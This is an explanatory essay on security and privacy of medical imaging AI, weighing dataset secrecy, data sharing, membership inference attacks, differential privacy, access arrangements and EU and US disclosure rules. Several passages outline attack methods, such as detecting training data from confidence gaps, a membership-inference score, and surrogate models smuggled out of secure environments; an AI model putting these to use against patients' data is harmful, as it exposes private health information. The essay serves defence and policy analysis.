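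Leaked training images are harder to replace than a leaked cryptographic key. Software can generate a new key in well under a second, and the old key is no help in guessing it. A developer whose training images leak has to collect others, retrain the model, evaluate it again and possibly seek new regulatory approval. Even then, the new model may share the old one's weaknesses, since attacks can transfer between models trained on different patients' images.

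A key is also very hard to guess. A 128-bit key, which is a common length, has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a guess with one wrong bit is useless. If a company instead trains a chest X-ray model on an undisclosed subset of ten public collections, there are only 2¹⁰ − 1, or 1,023, possible subsets, so the secret is equivalent to a key of about 10 bits. The attacker may not even need to find the right subset, since a surrogate model trained on all ten collections could work nearly as well.

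An attacker who can query a model might also be able to infer which datasets it was trained on. Models are usually a little more confident about images they saw in training, so the attacker could submit images from a public collection and check for higher confidence. As a made-up example, suppose the model's confidence in the correct label averages 0.01 higher for training images, with a standard deviation of 0.2 across images. One image would be too few to detect this difference. With 10,000 images from the suspected collection and 10,000 comparable images from elsewhere, the standard error of the difference between the averages is 0.2 × √(2/10,000), or about 0.003, so a gap of 0.01 would be detectable. The attacker would need the model's confidence scores, and the two sets of images would have to be comparable because different scanners could produce a similar gap.

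A private archive is a better secret than a list of public collections because outsiders have no short list of candidates to try, but it still can't be replaced quickly. These weaknesses make secrecy a poor main defence, but they don't rule out the supporting role that Bortsova and colleagues give it.

### The case for sharing more

Seastedt, Schwab and colleagues (2022), in *Global healthcare fairness*, argue that hospitals should share more data. They were responding to concerns about privacy rather than adversarial attacks, but many of the drawbacks of closing a dataset are the same whatever the reason.

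Their main example is MIMIC, a database of more than 50,000 intensive-care admissions to a Boston hospital, which researchers have used in thousands of publications. They also cite a skin cancer classifier that performed about as well as dermatologists. Its developers combined open-access images with data from Stanford University into a collection about a hundred times larger than earlier ones. A larger and more varied collection can help a model work on patients from other hospitals.

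Pooling data from several hospitals can also reveal unfair models. Seastedt and colleagues describe software for breast cancer slides whose predictions reflected patients' ethnicity instead of the biology of their tumours. Each hospital stained its slides slightly differently, and one treated more Black patients than many of the others, so the software could use the stain as a clue to ethnicity. This would be hard to notice with slides from only one hospital.

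MIMIC's example supports data sharing in general more strongly than it supports free downloads, because users have to sign an agreement before they get the data. Leo Anthony Celi, last author of *Global healthcare fairness*, helped create MIMIC, so he knows its benefits well but is not a neutral judge of them.

Seastedt and colleagues also argue that stricter rules would exclude poorer countries, whose hospitals have less money and staff for compliance. They concede that no data directly support this. Current data sharing has not prevented exclusion either. They report that 70% of US data come from three wealthy states, and that data-sharing platforms include fewer than a third of the states. Hospitals that lack electronic records or reliable electricity need investment in these before open access can help them.

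Closing collections would also take away images that defenders use for adversarial training and label checks.

### Privacy attacks and the 2026 *Nature* study

Privacy attacks harm people whose records are in the training data, while adversarial attacks harm patients whose images the model reads later. A restriction can reduce one risk and leave the other unchanged. For instance, removing faces from head scans protects identities but barely hinders someone training a surrogate model to find brain tumours. Withholding the diagnoses makes that training harder but does little to hide who is in the scans.

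Seastedt and colleagues searched for cases in which someone had identified a person from open health data. They reviewed 65 medical articles and found few reports. Of 186 US news stories over five years, 23 discussed an actual case of identification, and none of those cases involved health data. This is somewhat reassuring, but an insurer that secretly identified patients would have no reason to tell a journalist.

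Researchers have trained a network on ChestX-ray14 to judge whether two X-rays show the same person, even if the images were taken years apart. A match alone doesn't reveal a name, but someone who already has a named patient's X-ray could use the network to find that patient's other images in a public collection.

In June 2026, *Nature* published "Disparate privacy risks from medical AI", a study of models rather than datasets. Moritz Knolle and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich, Imperial College London and the Hasso Plattner Institute examined membership inference, in which an attacker tries to find out whether a model was trained on a particular person's data.

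Knolle explains the method in Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*. He takes a patient's record and compares the target's predicted probability with that of a model of his own that has never seen the record. In its simplest form, the comparison is

$$m(x) = p_{\text{target}}(y\mid x) - p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

where x is the record, y is its diagnosis and p_ref is the probability from Knolle's own model. A large positive value suggests that the target trained on the record.

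The team attacked models built on seven medical datasets. Physics World gives the sizes of two of them, 21,799 electrocardiograms and 377,110 chest X-rays. The X-ray set is probably MIMIC-CXR, which has the same number of images.

Earlier studies had found that such attacks did no better than guessing, but they averaged the results over all patients, which can hide a few people at great risk. Suppose an attacker can identify 1% of patients with certainty and has to guess for the rest. The overall success rate would be 0.99 × 50% + 0.01 × 100%, or 50.5%, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing.

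Knolle and colleagues measured the risk for each patient. According to TUM's *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026), many attacks failed, but the researchers could link some patients to a model with almost 100% certainty. Larger models put more patients at risk. Nature Asia's press release, *Health sciences* (2026), lists people with rare diseases and people from racial minorities among the higher-risk groups. TUM does not say how many patients were highly exposed, and a hospital would need that number to decide how much protection is worth paying for.

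The harm from revealing that a person's data was used to train a model depends on what the model is for. Ntumba, writing for Imperial, quotes the computer scientist Ben Glocker, who says that this reveals little if the model learned from a broad population. But if the model predicts how well a cancer treatment will work, it suggests that the person has had cancer. An insurer who found this out could charge them more.

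According to TUM, the attacker needs access to the model, the person's record, and comparison models trained on the same type of data. Public datasets could help the attacker train those comparison models. But if the target model was trained only on a freely downloadable dataset, the attacker can look for the person's image there. The attack therefore adds the most risk for models trained on private data, which is a stronger reason to restrict access to those models than to close public datasets.

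This matches the researchers' own proposals. They want developers to assess the risk to each patient before releasing a model and to control who can use it. They also recommend differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that no single patient can affect the result much. In its basic form, it guarantees

$$\Pr[A(D)\in S] \;\le\; e^{\kappa}\,\Pr[A(D')\in S]$$

A is the training procedure, D and D′ are datasets that differ only in one patient's data, and S is any set of possible trained models. The privacy limit κ is usually written ε, but it is unrelated to the perturbation budget. Seeing the model can multiply an attacker's odds that the patient was in the data by at most e^κ. If the attacker starts at a probability of 50%, a limit of 0.1 allows it to rise to 52.5%. A limit of 8 allows 99.97%, which is almost no guarantee, so a vendor's claim to use differential privacy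 means little without the value of κ.

Knolle says that the noise leaves diagnostic accuracy intact. Li Xiong, a computer scientist at Emory University, is more cautious, saying in RSNA's *Medical Imaging AI Opens a Pandora's Box of Privacy-Related Risks* that privacy protections also have to preserve subtle findings, rare conditions and performance on underrepresented groups. Noise may do the most damage in these cases, because a model has few examples of a rare disease and the noise limits what it can learn from each one.

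Differential privacy was not designed to stop adversarial examples. Privacy and adversarial risks both support caution about publishing the weights of a model trained on private patient data, since the weights would help someone test whether a particular patient was in the training set and would also allow a white-box attack.

### Five ways to provide data

A data holder has more choices than publishing everything or nothing. The table compares five of them.

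| Arrangement | Attackers it hinders | Main cost to research | Copies already released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free download | None | None | The holder cannot recall them |
| Credentialed access | People unwilling to identify themselves or accept the terms | Delay and paperwork | The holder knows who received them but cannot check that users delete them |
| Secure analysis environment | Anyone who needs to take the images away | Harder to combine collections or repeat a study | Earlier downloads stay in circulation |
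| Federated training | Outsiders, but not staff at participating hospitals | Researchers cannot inspect images from other hospitals | Earlier downloads stay in circulation, as do trained models |
| Private data added to public data | Outsiders with only the public part | Outsiders cannot check the private part | The public part stays available |

None of these arrangements can withdraw a collection that thousands of people have already downloaded, so restriction works best before the first release. Google, for example, cancelled plans to publish a large set of chest X-rays after finding that some still contained patients' details.

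Credentialed access deters casual misuse and gives investigators a list of names. But the likely fraudsters include clinicians, who could often pass the training course and give a plausible research purpose. Moving ChestX-ray14 to credentialed access would inconvenience new researchers, and old copies would still circulate.

In a secure analysis environment, researchers work on the holder's computers and take away only approved results. This prevents ordinary copying of the data, but an attacker could train a surrogate there and ask to export its weights. A reviewer would find it hard to refuse, since the surrogate would look like any other disease classifier. Banning all model exports would prevent this but would also stop honest researchers from using or sharing their models.

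In federated training, each hospital keeps its images and trains a copy of a shared model. A coordinator then combines the copies, typically as a weighted average:

$$\theta = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\theta_k$$

Hospital k has nₖ of the n total images and returns the weights θₖ. The coordinator sends the new weights θ to every hospital, and the process repeats. An outsider never gets the images, but a dishonest employee at any participating hospital may get the full weights and could attack the model directly.

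Federated training also has privacy limits. RSNA reports that attackers can sometimes reconstruct training data from the updates hospitals exchange. Seastedt and colleagues think that biased models would be harder to detect if each researcher saw only local data. They add that hospitals would have to record and label their images consistently, and that federated training may make less use of rare cases than pooling the data would.

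Adding private images to public ones is the easiest option for a company that already has an archive. It prevents an attacker from training a surrogate on exactly the same data, but Bortsova and colleagues did not test such a mixture, so it is unclear how many private images a company would need. If most of the training set is public, attacks built on a surrogate trained on the public part may still transfer well. Attackers can also use general-purpose open models as surrogates for some targets, whichever arrangement a data holder chooses.

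### Disclosure rules in the EU and the United States

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI, which includes most diagnostic imaging software, to be robust. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, developers must protect these systems against data poisoning, adversarial examples and breaches of confidentiality, with measures that suit the risks. They must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions.

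The full wording, which activeMind.legal reproduces, first requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties". A dermatologist with a valid account hardly fits that description. The next paragraph covers inputs designed to cause a mistake, with no mention of who made them, so it may apply to the dermatologist, but courts have not had a chance to decide.

The European Commission's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, written while the Act was still a proposal, explains that the cybersecurity duty in Article 15 applies to the whole AI system, not only the model. A developer could therefore count signed images and access controls towards compliance. The article does not require developers to keep their training data secret.

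Developers of medical devices have until 2 August 2028 to comply. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the original deadline by a year, partly because technical standards were late. The amendment also lets the European Commission limit duties that existing product law already covers to an equivalent level.

The industry had wanted a larger change. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), MedTech Europe complains that industrial AI won an exemption and medical devices did not. According to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026), a separate proposal from December 2025 would make device law the main framework for these products. The duties could therefore change again before the deadline.

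Other parts of the AI Act require disclosure. Developers must describe the origin and main characteristics of their training data in technical documentation, which regulators can inspect but the public normally cannot. That fits Bortsova and colleagues' advice. Article 13 is harder to reconcile with their advice, because it requires the instructions for users to include relevant information about the training data where appropriate. Once hospitals across Europe have those instructions, a determined attacker can probably get a copy.

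The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance contains a similar conflict. In its January 2025 draft on AI-enabled devices, the agency asks manufacturers to consider data poisoning, model theft and altered inputs. It also encourages them to describe the type of model and the development data in a device's public summary. US law requires manufacturers of connected devices to give the agency a list of the devices' software components, including open-source ones, and the agency's cybersecurity guidance recommends sharing that list with users. Hospitals need it to find known flaws, but it could reveal which standard tools the developer used.

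The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation that took effect in 2025, uses the secure analysis environment approach. Most of its rules on research use apply from March 2029. Researchers and companies will be able to apply for a permit to train and test medical AI on health records, but they may download only non-personal data. Knolle's results complicate that rule, because a trained model can reveal that a person's record was in its training data. The regulation also requires users to publish their results, so a company that trains a product this way cannot keep the whole project secret.

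The sharpest conflict is over whether developers should publish details of the patients and scanners in their training data. Bortsova and colleagues advise against it, but a hospital may want these details to judge whether a product suits its own patients. Detailed test results, which Bortsova and colleagues would leave public, can meet much of that need. A hospital that serves many older women learns more from the product's measured accuracy on older women than from their share of the training set.

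Test results cannot show whether the developer tested the product on images used to train it. Ruling that out requires comparing the images in the training and test sets, because datasets with different names can contain the same scans, as Kirchhoff and colleagues found. A regulator or an independent laboratory could make the comparison in confidence and publish only the result.
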